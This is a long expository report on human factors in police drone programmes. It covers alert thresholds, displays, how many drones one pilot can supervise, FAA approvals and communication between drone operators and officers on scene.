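If the software's errors are independent, the high threshold looks far better, because the operator needs only one correct alert to find the man. But the errors may share a cause. If branches hide most of his body in all ten pictures, the software could miss him in every one. Requiring two flagged pictures in a row has a similar weakness, since a warm rock that looks like a person in one picture will probably look like one in the next.

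The low threshold produces an alert about every minute and a half for nearly three hours, and people adapt to that. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time while they did another task. Most people responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true. This may be a sensible use of time overall, but someone who responds to only a quarter of the alarms cannot ensure that those are the true ones.

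Skydio says the Los Angeles police already average more than 9,000 markers a day on its drone software, or about one every ten seconds. These prompts are calls for service, and most are presumably real, but few can need a drone. The force has to filter them by type of call and distance from a dock, or pilots will stop reading them.

It is also hard to know how many alerts are false. *DFR Gunshot Response*, by BRINC, another drone maker, says that only 17 per cent of 3,383 gunshot alerts in Pueblo, Colorado, over two years came with an emergency call. BRINC concludes that most of these incidents would otherwise have gone unaddressed. Some of the alerts without a call may have been unreported gunfire and others fireworks, but the figure doesn't show how many were each. A drone that arrives within a minute or two could help a force find out, if pilots record what they see on every flight, including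 when they see nothing.

The best threshold depends on the consequences of an alert. When searching for a lost child, officers may accept a hundred false alerts if each takes a few seconds to check. An alert that someone is carrying a gun could send armed officers towards a person holding a phone, so it needs much stronger evidence and a human check first. Software can also grade its alerts, drawing a thin outline around a possible person and sounding a tone only for a probable one.

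### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

Officers can check software more easily if they can see what it is about to do and why. Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues tested this in 2016 with people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. Software proposed two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Some displays showed only the plans, others added the software's reasons, and the most detailed also showed its uncertainty. People judged the plans more accurately when the display showed more information, without taking longer or having a heavier workload.

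Gabrecht's results are less favourable. People considered a rescue robot more competent and its messages clearer when it explained itself, but neither explanations nor greater transparency improved the team's performance or changed people's workload. The robot's reliability mattered more. Explanations may raise trust without helping anyone notice a mistake, so a force should be wary of choosing an interface because officers say they like its explanations.

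Explanations can also slow officers down. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word message takes seven and a half seconds to read, during which a drone at 10 metres per second flies 75 metres. People in Mercado and colleagues' experiment were choosing between plans, but a pilot who is already following a car needs something shorter, such as a line on the map for the planned route and a label reading "Avoiding crane". The interface can give the full reasons when the pilot asks for them or reviews the flight.

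Pictures often work better than text for showing operators what the automation plans to do. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a display for remote ship operators that draws a planned avoidance manoeuvre on the camera image and on a map while the operator considers whether to override it. The researchers tested the handover in only five sessions, which was enough to explore what operators needed but not to show that the display made ships safer. A similar display for a drone would show the pilot that the planned route passes over a school playground before the drone gets there.

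Uncertainty is harder to display accurately. In the search for the missing man, software might label a warm shape "person, 95%" because it detects 95 per cent of people, although only 9 per cent of its alerts are right. The force would need to base the displayed figure on how often officers found a person after past alerts. If it lacks that data, the label "possible person" is less misleading than a percentage.

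Another remedy is to vary the level of automation. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996, using the same kind of flight task as the 1993 experiment. After 40 minutes, people were catching few of the software's failures. Some then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than people who had relied on the software throughout. Similarly, a force could have pilots fly part of a quiet patrol by hand. However, each change of mode can cause confusion, so the pilot should start or at least confirm it.

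### Studying where operators look

A designer who wants to direct an operator's attention first needs to know where it normally goes. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built a tool that records an operator's gaze and then helps the operator explain it. They tested it on 12 people with no background in such work. Each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway for a missing person. The screen showed six camera views, three of each robot.

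Afterwards the participants replayed some of the moments when their eyes had moved from one picture to another, and noted why they had switched. A language model grouped these reasons into patterns, which the participants could correct.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how strongly each activity attracted attention by dividing its share of the gaze shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. If a robot moved its gripper for 10 per cent of the session and this drew 20 per cent of the shifts, the score would be 2. Precise movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. One participant was bored when a robot got stuck, and became interested again when the robot seemed to find something new.

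This pattern is worrying for a police supervisor because a robot that has stopped moving may be the one that needs help. The control unit shouldn't rely on the operator to notice a stopped robot. It could highlight only the pictures from robots that have made no progress for a set time.

The 12 participants differed in where they looked, but they agreed much more when they watched the same scenario. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings of which actions drew attention scored 0.24 across all participants and 0.54 to 0.70 within each scenario. Part of this result could come from the method, since participants had to talk aloud to the robots as they watched. The study suggests that a force should start by examining how its officers watch each type of task, such as a patrol or a building search. It does not yet justify designing a separate screen for each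 officer.

The participants' explanations may also be unreliable, since one participant couldn't tell whether the replay had restored a memory or created a false one. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a display based on these patterns helps operators notice problems sooner.

A drawback of gaze records is that supervisors could use them to monitor staff. Zhou and colleagues recommend clear limits on who can see the data, how long the organisation keeps them and what it uses them for. Police officers may be especially concerned, since a recording that shows an officer looking at the wrong screen could become evidence after a death.

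## One officer supervising several robots

A drone that flies itself to a call leaves its pilot with little to do on the way, so a police force may want that pilot to supervise a second or third drone. The number of drones one officer can manage depends on how long each can be left alone and how much attention it needs when the officer returns to it.

### Estimating how many robots one person can handle

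Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without its operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to it before leaving it alone. Together, these times give the fan-out, which *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) defines as an estimate of how many robots a user can effectively operate at once. The paper takes the measure from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich.

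Suppose a patrol drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the officer has time for three 20-second turns with other drones. Adding the first drone makes four:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4

The officer may also have to wait during each interaction, for example when a drone must climb over a building before its camera shows anything useful. The American engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the interaction time. The following table shows how quickly the result changes.

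| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 60 s | 20 s | 0 s | 4 |
| Quiet patrol with waiting | 60 s | 20 s | 20 s | 2.5 |
| Tense scene | 5 s | 20 s | 0 s | 1.25 |

The number of drones has to be rounded down to a whole number. With three drones in the second situation, the officer would get back to each one after 80 seconds, 20 seconds too late. With two drones in the tense scene, the officer would leave each one unattended for 20 seconds, four times as long as is acceptable.

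Even in the first situation, four drones are too many for most police work. Each needs the officer for 20 of every 80 seconds, or a quarter of the time, so four leave no time for the radio or the notes on the next call. An officer who keeps a fifth of the time for those tasks can supervise three drones, since the remaining 80% is enough for 3.2.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an officer who turns to another drone can start work on it at once. In the experiment with traffic clips described earlier, people needed about 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were. If a police pilot needs 10 seconds to make sense of each new scene, a 20-second interaction becomes 30 seconds, and the fan-out on a quiet patrol falls from 4 to 3. A pilot who leaves one drone's video just as a man reaches into his bag may also still be thinking about the man while looking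 at the next drone's video.

The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If four drones need it at the same moment and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits for a minute. If each drone needs urgent attention 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two drones will both need it at once 1 per cent of the time. At least two will need it at once about 5 per cent of the time in a group of four, and about 11 per cent in a group of six, or nearly seven minutes in every hour. Real emergencies often aren't independent, because a thunderstorm or a failed internet connection can affect every drone at once.

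Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable work. A drone hovering above a closed road may do its job for ten minutes without anyone touching the controls, while a drone following a runner may lose him in seconds. One of the rescue teams that Scholtz and colleagues studied took a second robot into the test arena only to relay radio signals. This simple job added little work, so two robots don't necessarily require twice as much attention as one.

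Finally, as Scholtz and colleagues point out, it is hard to work out how to improve an interface from performance measures like fan-out. A fan-out of 2 might be due to a slow menu, a drone that often gets stuck or a scene that is difficult to understand, and each needs a different remedy. A force could find the cause by timing the parts of an interaction separately.

### Evidence from six drones to a hundred

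*Human-Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), written for the Canadian military, found that giving an operator more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situational awareness, but its effect on task performance was inconsistent. Most military vehicles then needed several people each. Drones have since become much more automated, and three newer US studies give very different impressions of what one person can supervise.

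The first comes from Anzen Unmanned, a drone safety consultancy, and Asylon, which sells security drones. The FAA funded it, and the results are in Ljungren (2023), *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS*. The second is a collaboration between Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) describe it in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. The third is a computer model from ASSURE, the FAA's university research alliance, published in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). Adams led the work on the second and third.

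| | Ljungren | Adams and colleagues | ASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Security patrol with live video | Parcel delivery | Parcel delivery, and lighting controlled fires along a ridge |
| Who took part | Seven operators in simulation, two in flight tests | Six Wing pilots in simulation | Nobody: a computer model |
| Drones per operator | Up to six | About 30, then 76 on average | Up to 100 for delivery, up to 11 for fires |
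| Main result | Operators managed six, but three aircraft warnings at once were too many | Workload was about the same with both numbers | Workload rose with the number of drones, and the fire team's supervisor was often overloaded with only four |

### Six security drones

Ljungren's team calculated how many drones one operator could supervise before testing the limit. They listed everything an operator has to do for one drone and estimated how long each task takes. Some tasks, such as checking the instruments, must be repeated within a set interval. Others follow an event, such as a warning about an approaching aircraft, and have a deadline. The team assumed that an operator can do only one task at a time and must start a task again if interrupted. They then combined the timetables of two, three and more drones until the operator could no longer make every check on time. For Asylon's drones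 and this mission, the limit was six.

For example, in the calculation for an approaching aircraft, the operator needs 5 seconds to process the warning, 2 to order the drone to descend and 2 to see the change of mode, a total of 9 seconds. The operator then has to look at the drone for 2 seconds in every 10 until the danger has passed. One such drone therefore takes up a fifth of the operator's time and two take up two fifths, not counting the time spent on the other drones.

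This limit relies on a lot of automation. The drones flew planned routes and stayed inside set boundaries. They returned by themselves if the link failed or the battery ran low, and descended automatically when they detected an aircraft that was broadcasting its position. A drone that needed its operator for any of these tasks would have a much shorter neglect time.

The operator sat in front of six monitors. Each drone had its own vertical strip with a coloured border. The strip contained the weather, nearby air traffic, live video, controls, a small map and a message log. When a drone needed an immediate response, its border flashed red and an alarm sounded. The operator could order all the drones to hold, land or return with one command. A tablet with its own mobile connection was the backup if the monitors or the control room's internet failed.

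In May 2023, seven operators went through more than 50 simulated operations with problems such as lost links, lightning, failed monitors and an operator who suddenly had to leave. Ljungren reports no safety problems. The flight tests in June used two operators and combined two or three real drones with simulated ones, for a total of 47 real and 40 simulated flights. Two of the real drones flew at a busy airport in Rome, New York, where unplanned aircraft made the work harder than the team intended.

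On average, drones began to avoid an aircraft 3.9 seconds after a warning, well within the 9 seconds allowed. But in one test, two drones were already avoiding aircraft when a third warning came, and the response to it took 24.7 seconds. This is about the 27 seconds it would take an operator to handle three warnings by hand, one after another, at 9 seconds each. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers more than 1.2 kilometres in 24.7 seconds. The drones still kept a safe distance, and one of the warnings came from an overly cautious setting, but Ljungren concludes that the third warning exceeded what the operator could handle.

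The team had assumed that three simultaneous warnings would be extremely rare, because its rules place each drone in a separate area at least five miles from an airport. Police may not be able to follow those rules, because they can't choose where emergencies happen. Several of a city's drones may also be flying close together, where one helicopter can set off a warning for all of them.

The median workload score on the NASA-TLX was 23 out of 100. Ljungren compares this with medians of 52 for air traffic control and 56 for operating robots, from an earlier analysis of many studies. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the median of 23 covers the whole crew, including supervisors and the safety pilots who stood beside the drones. Some supervisors and safety pilots said they were bored at times. The median also doesn't show the highest score, 87, which came from a test with six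 drones and simultaneous aircraft warnings in three places.

The one-to-six ratio also leaves out the other people who took part. A supervisor sat near the operator, and each site could have its own safety pilot, so a six-drone operation involved up to eight people. The safety pilots inspected the drones, watched the sky and warned the operator about aircraft. A docked police drone with good detection equipment may not need someone beside it, but a force that copies the ratio without the safety pilots has to find another way to do their work.

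The security incidents in the tests matter most for policing. When one of the six drones found something suspicious, the operator handed that drone to the supervisor, who watched the scene while the operator looked after the other five. The supervisors felt that they could give surveillance more attention than the operators could. The tests therefore support one person monitoring six routine patrols, with a second person ready to take over any drone that finds something. They don't show that one person can handle more than one incident at a time.

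### Lessons for the display and the crew

The first design put each drone's name and location at the top of the upper screens, and operators had trouble tracking which drone was which. The team moved this information to a more central position before the flight tests, and crews said it helped. For police, a mix-up between drones could send officers to the wrong street, so the drone's name and the call's address should stay next to the video.

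Operators sometimes didn't notice that a drone had started returning to its launch point, or forgot to restart a drone's mission after it had avoided an aircraft. A drone hovering while it waits for a command looks much like one hovering to watch a scene. The display could show "Waiting for you to resume" and how long the drone has been waiting. It should also stop alerting the operator when a flight is over. Asylon's status label kept flashing after the drone had landed safely, which drew attention to a drone that didn't need it.

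Sound was a bigger problem. Alarms went off during routine checks before and after launch, so an operator with six drones often heard one that meant nothing. The designers had made the alarms for approaching aircraft impossible to silence so that operators would stay alert, but the constant noise distracted operators and made them less sensitive to real warnings. After the tests, the team required that operators be able to mute a warning by acknowledging it, and that any new warning turn the sound back on.

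Launching drones also took attention away from the ones already flying. During one launch of six, the operator seemed too absorbed in the checklists to monitor the drones in the air. Police launch drones when a call arrives, which may be when another scene is getting dangerous. The software could run the routine checks and alert the pilot only if one fails.

Handing over several drones at once took longer than handing over one. When an operator had to leave without warning, the supervisor needed about 30 seconds to understand the situation and reach the safety pilots. The team then required that a supervisor be able to see an operator's safety displays within five seconds. The supervisor may still need longer to understand them, and one who takes over four police drones also needs to know why each one is there. A one-line summary for each drone, such as "Watching rear door, two officers inside",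 would help.

Ljungren recommends that an organisation test its own limit with at least five representative operators, not its best ones, first in simulation and then, with at least two of them, in real flights. The tests should include a failed internet connection, a handover caused by sudden illness and several problems at once. In the flight tests, the operator with more gaming experience and a military background reported a lower workload, but two people are too few to show that those were the reasons. A police force would learn more from testing its ordinary pilots on a busy evening's recorded calls.

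### Nearly a hundred delivery drones

The Wing study seems to show that a pilot can supervise far more than six drones. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions with Wing's simulator and normal pilot interface. The first session had about 30 drones in the air, and the second had a target of 80 to 100. The second session averaged about 76 drones overall, but the average differed between the two weeks of the study, at about 90 in one and 62 in the other, for unexplained reasons.

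During each session, simulated aircraft entered the area, first one and later two, and then the weather became too bad for flying. The researchers estimated workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. On a scale of 0 to 100, with 20 to 59 counted as normal, the average was about 29 in both sessions and never reached the overload range. The method differs from the NASA-TLX, so this 29 isn't comparable with Asylon's 23. The pilots also correctly answered more than 92 per cent of the questions about situational awareness.

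Adams and colleagues go further than their evidence when they say that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Only six pilots provided usable results, all of them men who already worked for Wing. Wing, which had an interest in the outcome, also supplied the simulator, the interface and the training centre, and its staff helped run the experiment. Every pilot did the session with more drones second, when the task was familiar, so practice may have hidden some of the extra work.

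The awareness questions were also fairly easy to get right. The researchers used the same three questions throughout, and the correct answer to two of them was nearly always "no". None of the questions tested whether the pilot had noticed a particular drone. The pilots' response to a change in the weather was more revealing. In the first session, with about 30 drones, four of the six pilots still had not paused deliveries two minutes after the weather report changed, and three had not done so after five minutes. The pilots' workload was comfortable, but they missed a line of text that should have led them to stop the whole operation. A police control unit should announce such a change instead of relying on the pilot to read it.

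Still, the main result is plausible for Wing's system, because software assigned the orders, flew the routes and made the deliveries, so the pilots didn't have to control each drone. The pilot could pause the system, which stopped new departures, or order drones to land, though the experiment left out the landing option. Eye tracking showed that the pilots spent most of their time looking at the map of other aircraft. Whether 30 or 90 drones were in the air, the pilots mainly had to decide whether deliveries should continue.

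### A model that contradicts the pilots

Adams and colleagues also used a computer model to predict workload in the Wing study. The model predicted 78 for the session with fewer drones and 92 for the session with more, both well into overload, while the sensors gave about 29. The researchers attribute the difference to the limits of the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work.

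The model has its origin in ASSURE's earlier project. The original software added the same amount of workload for every extra drone, so a hundred drones would be a hundred times as much work as one. The researchers thought this unrealistic and replaced it with a formula based on how people search a picture:

workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)

Here a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones, ln is the natural logarithm, and r sets how quickly workload grows. With r at 0.5, the value used for the Wing study, four drones are 1.7 times as much work as one, 30 are 2.7 times as much, and 76 are 3.2 times as much. Going from 30 drones to 76 adds only about 17 per cent to the workload.

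ASSURE reports that the number of drones was a main driver of workload in its simulations, but this result is largely an assumption of the model, because the formula guarantees that more drones mean more workload. Shift lengths and breaks made no significant difference, but this too is largely an assumption, because the main model did not make the simulated supervisor's performance decline over time. Ljungren's team, which worked with real people, recommends a break of at least 15 minutes every two hours.

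ASSURE's more useful contribution is its distinction between drones that work independently and drones that have to coordinate. Each delivery drone can finish its job whatever the others do. In the fire scenario, some drones drop burning spheres along a ridge while others watch the fire, so a delay to one affects the rest. In the model, a supervisor with only four of these drones was often overloaded. The researchers suspect from their field experience that the predicted workload is too high, and the Wing results also support this suspicion. Coordination probably still adds work, though, and police drones often need it. Two drones watching the front and back of a house have to cover each other's blind spots, and if one leaves to change its battery, the pilot has to decide which door to stop watching.

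The model also showed that workload rose only briefly when the supervisor handed an affected drone to a colleague who specialized in taking over problems. Industry experts told the researchers to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, or about 14 a day for a hundred drones, and said the drones would handle most of these by themselves. The researchers did not model several events at once or one problem leading to another, the cases that overwhelmed the operator in Asylon's flight test.

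### Why delivery results may not carry over to police

In the Wing study, the number of decisions hardly grew with the number of drones, but delivery pilots don't need to understand what is happening at each address. Police send a drone because somebody needs to understand the scene, and automation can't yet do that reliably. Each additional call therefore gives the police pilot more people to watch, more officers to inform and another place where something may happen next.

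Live video also makes it harder to divide attention. A pilot who looks at four video panels in turn, for five seconds each, leaves each scene unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. With six panels, the gap is 25 seconds. Someone can throw away a gun or climb through a window in less time. A map can show the positions of 90 drones at a glance, but nobody can follow 90 videos at once, and the pilots in the Wing study didn't have to.

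The number of drones a police pilot can handle therefore probably depends on what the drones are doing. A drone on its way to a call or back to its dock is similar to a delivery drone, and one pilot could supervise several. A drone on a quiet patrol is similar to Asylon's. Once a drone has to follow someone or look for a weapon, its neglect time falls to a few seconds and it needs its own operator. A force could set separate limits on drones in the air and active scenes, such as four drones but only one active scene per pilot. None of the three studies tested such a rule with police, so a force would have to try it in exercises first.

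### One pilot and four police drones

US rules normally prohibit one person from flying more than one small drone at a time, but the FAA can waive the restriction. In 2025 and 2026 it approved operations in which one pilot supervises up to four Skydio drones. Fourteen organisations held such approvals in March 2026, a tiny fraction of those with a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight.

Accounts differ on how to get FAA approval to fly several drones at once. Skydio describes a streamlined process, while others report that the FAA reviews each case. The FAA's fast process for first-responder drones doesn't support Skydio's account, because it doesn't cover flying several at once. That requires a separate review, which can still reuse earlier work. Ljungren describes a 2019 waiver that let a company demonstrate several drones at once, using different models, at any US site that met a checklist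 the FAA had accepted. A police force may therefore be able to reuse much of another applicant's safety case.

Skydio's interface puts all the drones on one shared map and gives each its own video panel. The pilot can take over any drone with one click or send a command to all of them at once. The map helps the pilot see which drone is nearest to a new call and whether two routes cross, while the panels show what is happening at each scene. This division is sensible, but the pilot has to match each panel to a symbol on the map. Asylon's coloured borders would help if the map used the same colours, with a name or number for pilots who can't distinguish them.

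One-click takeover saves time at the start of an interaction but creates a risk for the other three drones, which may get hardly any attention while the pilot steers one between buildings by hand. A force should decide what those drones will do in the meantime before it uses this function. They could hover if the space around them is clear, or a second pilot could take them over. The panel for the drone under manual control also needs to stand out, because a pilot who has just switched drones may push the stick while still thinking about the previous one.

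A command to all drones is most useful when a helicopter approaches or the weather worsens, but it may do harm if only one drone has a problem. "All return" would take the camera away from officers searching a house, and "all land" could put a drone down in traffic. The button could show what the command will affect, such as "Hold 4 drones: 1 is following a suspect". The pilot could then leave one drone out, provided this takes no longer than commanding them all. A hold is easy to reverse, so the drones should stop first, and the pilot can then release them one by one.

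Approval under aviation rules for one pilot to fly up to four drones mainly concerns whether the drones will endanger other aircraft and people on the ground. It doesn't show that the pilot can manage four incidents or will notice a knife in the third video panel. A force can measure how much its pilots notice by staging small events in recorded or simulated video and comparing how many they spot with one, two and four drones.

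### Displays and advice for larger fleets

Asylon needed six monitors for six drones, and a police control room can't keep adding screens. Researchers working on fleet displays in 2025 and 2026 turned to mixed reality, in which a headset adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real room. A pilot could see a model of the city on the desk, with each drone shown at its correct height next to its video. This would extend Nielsen and colleagues' combined display from one robot to several, but the pilot would still have to interpret each video. A headset may also be tiring over a shift, and a colleague without one can't see what the pilot is looking at.

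Advising software instead suggests which drone the pilot should look at next, or which one to send to a new call. The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. In the example with 20 seconds of interaction and 20 of waiting, advice that saved 10 seconds per interaction would raise the fan-out from 2.5 to 3. If the pilot took five seconds to read and check the advice, the fan-out would rise only to about 2.7.

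The software may also get the order wrong. If it ranks drones by movement, it could place video of a crowd leaving a football match above video of a man lying still in an alley. A pilot who relies too heavily on the ranking, a form of automation bias, may never look at the second video. The display should therefore show how long it has been since the pilot last looked at each video, including low-ranked ones, and give a short reason for the top ranking, such as "Drone 3: person no longer visible".

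Bray-Miners and colleagues' review found that automation, and interfaces that use more than one sense, can offset part of the extra workload and loss of awareness that come with supervising more vehicles. But the effects depended on each other in complicated ways, so an aid that works with two drones may not work with six. A police force should test the display, the advice and the number of drones together.

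### The roles proposed in Part 108

Part 108, the general US rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, was still under review in early December 2026. The FAA's August 2025 proposal would replace the traditional remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility for an organisation's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and step in when necessary. The proposal assumes highly automated drones that respond to simple commands, so coordinators would do little or no steering by hand.

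Until the government publishes a final version, the roles have no legal force, their details may change, and organisations that want one pilot to fly several drones still need individual approval.

The proposed flight coordinator's job is close to what the Wing pilots did, and fits the part of a police flight between the dock and the scene. It doesn't include working out what a suspect is doing or telling officers where to go. A police force that adopted these roles could have one coordinator oversee the flights and assign a separate officer to each active scene, who would point the camera and talk to the officers on the ground. This would save fewer staff than would be expected from a ratio of one to four, but somebody would be watching each scene where officers are relying on the video.

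## Communication with officers on scene and with the public

A drone operator can help the officers on the ground only if the right information reaches them in time. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes a 2019 call in Chula Vista about a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. A police drone arrived in less than a minute and a half. Its operator told the officers on their way that the man was acting strangely and seemed to be talking to himself, and they could also watch him on the computers in their cars. Then the operator saw him light a cigarette with the supposed handgun. The officers approached without drawing their weapons and arrested him for possessing drugs.

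In a similar case in Santa Monica, also in California, a drone's video first showed a teenager pulling what looked like a handgun out of a pocket. Later, while officers were still on their way, it showed a gas cartridge, which suggested a BB gun. If an operator has already reported a handgun, the correction has to reach everyone who heard that report. Both cases come from news stories about successful programmes, so they don't show how often operators misread an object or correct themselves too late.

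### What each person needs to know

In Chula Vista, the drone operator does part of a dispatcher's job. The Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* describes an operator who listens to emergency calls live and launches a drone based on what a caller says. The drone can leave before the dispatcher has finished assigning officers, Government Technology reports. In October 2023, this practice helped officers rescue a man from a burning car beside a freeway. The calls left the car's location unclear, and the pilot gave officers a more accurate location.

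Because of the head start, a dispatcher and a drone operator may tell the same officers different things. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020), the operator also monitors the computer system that dispatchers use to log and assign calls. If the operator also types observations into that system, everyone works from one record.

The most useful thing a drone operator can tell officers is sometimes that they don't need to come. Chula Vista's police say that about a quarter of their drone calls need no officers on the ground. In one case, a drone reached a petrol station where two people had reportedly been fighting, but the operator saw no fight. The operator phoned the shop's clerk, who came outside and said the two had left. The video alone could not have ruled out that they had gone indoors.

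The following table illustrates how much the needs of the people on one call can differ.

| Person | Main decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Whom to send, and whether to cancel them | Exact address, injuries, fire, number of people involved |
| Incident commander | Where to place officers | Changes at the scene, gaps in the cordon, areas the camera can't see |
| Officers at the door | Whether and how to go in | Where people are in relation to the door, what they are holding, how sure the operator is |
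| Drone operator | Where to point the camera | The officers' positions and plan, and what the commander wants to know next |

The operator also needs information from the officers on scene, which is easy to overlook. A pilot who doesn't know that officers are about to enter a building through the back may be filming the front.

### What gets lost in retelling

When only the pilot can see the video, everyone else depends on descriptions. Bhela, who has worked on such calls in California as a drone pilot, drone supervisor and incident commander, describes a typical chain in *Why every drone deployment needs a communications plan*. The pilot tells the commander what is happening, the commander repeats a version to the arrest team, and somebody briefs the arriving officers on that version.

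If each of these three retellings takes ten seconds and keeps 90 per cent of the details, the last officers to hear the message get about 73 per cent of the details (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), 30 seconds late. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second has moved 45 metres by then. Words that express doubt are easy to drop, so officers at the door can hear "he has a knife" when the original message was "he may have a knife".

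Directions can also mislead when the drone's camera and the officer face different ways. If the camera faces south, the left side of the picture is east, but east is on the right of an officer facing north towards the camera. "He's going left" would therefore send that officer the wrong way, while "he's going towards the blue van" works for both the operator and the officer. A control unit could help by labelling the edges of the picture with compass points and nearby street names.

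### Shared video and shared maps

Bhela's solution is to let anyone whose decisions depend on the video see it, but this can be difficult. Government Technology's *Oceanside Police Combine Drones With Zoom Video* reports that police in Oceanside, California, used an app that lagged when many people logged in. On several missions, the commander of the tactical team couldn't open the video. The department switched to sharing the pilot's phone screen in a Zoom meeting. In one operation, officers used the video to look through an apartment's blinds and see whether a stabbing suspect still had his knife. However, they could share video from only one drone at a time.

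Officers used the same meeting and password each time so that they could log in quickly in an emergency. However, someone who has left the team may still know the password, and the pilot is too busy to check who has joined. Individual logins would be safer, provided officers log in at the start of a shift rather than when a suspect appears.

Even when the technology works, giving everyone raw video can distract them from more urgent tasks. Bhela once watched a commander stare at a drone's video for three minutes without dealing with a gap in the perimeter or answering a question about where to position officers. The suspect didn't move in that time. An officer walking towards a door can spare even less attention for a phone, and needs a short spoken warning instead.

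Officers watching a shared video could fail to report a change because each assumes that someone else will. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. The students were deciding whether to help a stranger, though, not monitoring a screen.

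People may also interpret the same image differently. An officer looking at a phone may see a gun where the operator, on a large monitor, can make out a wallet. The video can also reach the phone several seconds later than it reaches the operator, and a clock in the picture would reveal the delay. The operator could also add a short caption that separates observation from interpretation, such as "Dark object in right hand, not identified".

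Bhela recommends appointing one "watcher", someone other than the pilot, to stand beside the commander. For example, if the pilot reports that a man is moving west along the fence, the watcher, who knows where the officers are, tells the commander that the man is heading for the gap on the south side. The commander then moves someone, updates the plan or deliberately decides to do nothing. When nothing changes, the watcher says "no change" every few minutes so the commander isn't left guessing.

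This is one practitioner's advice, and Bhela has founded a company that makes tools for incident command. Still, a force can appoint a watcher without buying anything, and could test the idea in exercises by recording how many staged events reach the commander and how quickly. The main drawback is that it requires an extra person, whom a small force may not have overnight.

Commanders with live video may also be tempted to direct individual officers. A commander who sees an officer standing beside a window may order him to move, not knowing that the officer is whispering to a child inside. The commander can sensibly set the goal and the limits and let the officers on scene choose their own movements, unless someone watching the video sees an immediate danger.

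For many people working on an incident, a shared map is more useful than the drone's video. It can show the officers, the cordon, the drone and an outline of the area the camera is filming, so a commander can see at once that nobody is watching the back gate. A map also needs less bandwidth than video, and an officer can check it at a glance. But a marker labelled "suspect" looks equally certain whether someone placed it five seconds or five minutes ago, so it should show its age and fade unless someone confirms it.

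### Crew size and control of the camera

*Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments* (Murphy, Pratt and Burke, 2008) studied 38 flights to inspect buildings after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. It concluded that a small drone at the time needed a pilot, a mission specialist to run the camera and a flight director to oversee the operation and its safety. Today's drones hold their position by themselves, which makes the pilot's job much easier, but someone still has to interpret the pictures and watch for danger.

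Police forces divide these jobs in different ways. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denver's police planned to assign two operators to each drone. In Chula Vista in 2023, the operator at headquarters flew the drone and pointed the camera, while a licensed pilot on the roof held another controller and could take over if a helicopter appeared. Skydio's *DFR in action* shows an officer at the scene launching the drone and then watching the sky while a pilot elsewhere flies it. The officer doesn't have to fly the drone, but can't keep watching the sky while also guarding a suspect.

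When a second person controls the camera, designers must decide what that person's screen should show. *Design and Field Evaluation of a Mission Specialist Interface* (Peschel, Duncan and Murphy, 2022) studied this with 26 specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. The specialists inspected a staged train derailment using a drone flown by an experienced pilot.

In the first experiment, 16 specialists either watched a copy of the pilot's video and told him how to move the camera, or moved it themselves by swiping and pinching on a tablet and couldn't ask him to do it. They felt more confident and comfortable when they could ask him (4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.56). With both versions, they had trouble telling what the camera was doing, and some tried to zoom in when it was already at its limit.

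The researchers therefore added a map, a compass and indicators for tilt and zoom, and let users either move the camera or ask the pilot. Ten specialists compared this version with one that only let them watch and ask. Nine felt more confident taking pictures with the new version, and eight felt more confident finding objects. On average they found objects in 3.3 seconds instead of 5.8, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

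Shared control also sometimes made the camera move too far. Each of the ten specialists at least once asked the pilot to move the camera while trying to make the same movement on the tablet, so the camera received both commands. A police control unit should let only one person move the camera at a time, show everyone who that is, and have a button for requesting control.

The six participants with command experience tended to prefer sharing control of the camera, and the other four asking the pilot. Ten people are too few to show how police commanders behave, but the result fits Bhela's concern that commanders get absorbed in the video. A commander who holds the camera controls has even less attention for the rest of the incident. It would be better for the commander to say what needs watching and the watcher or camera operator to find it.

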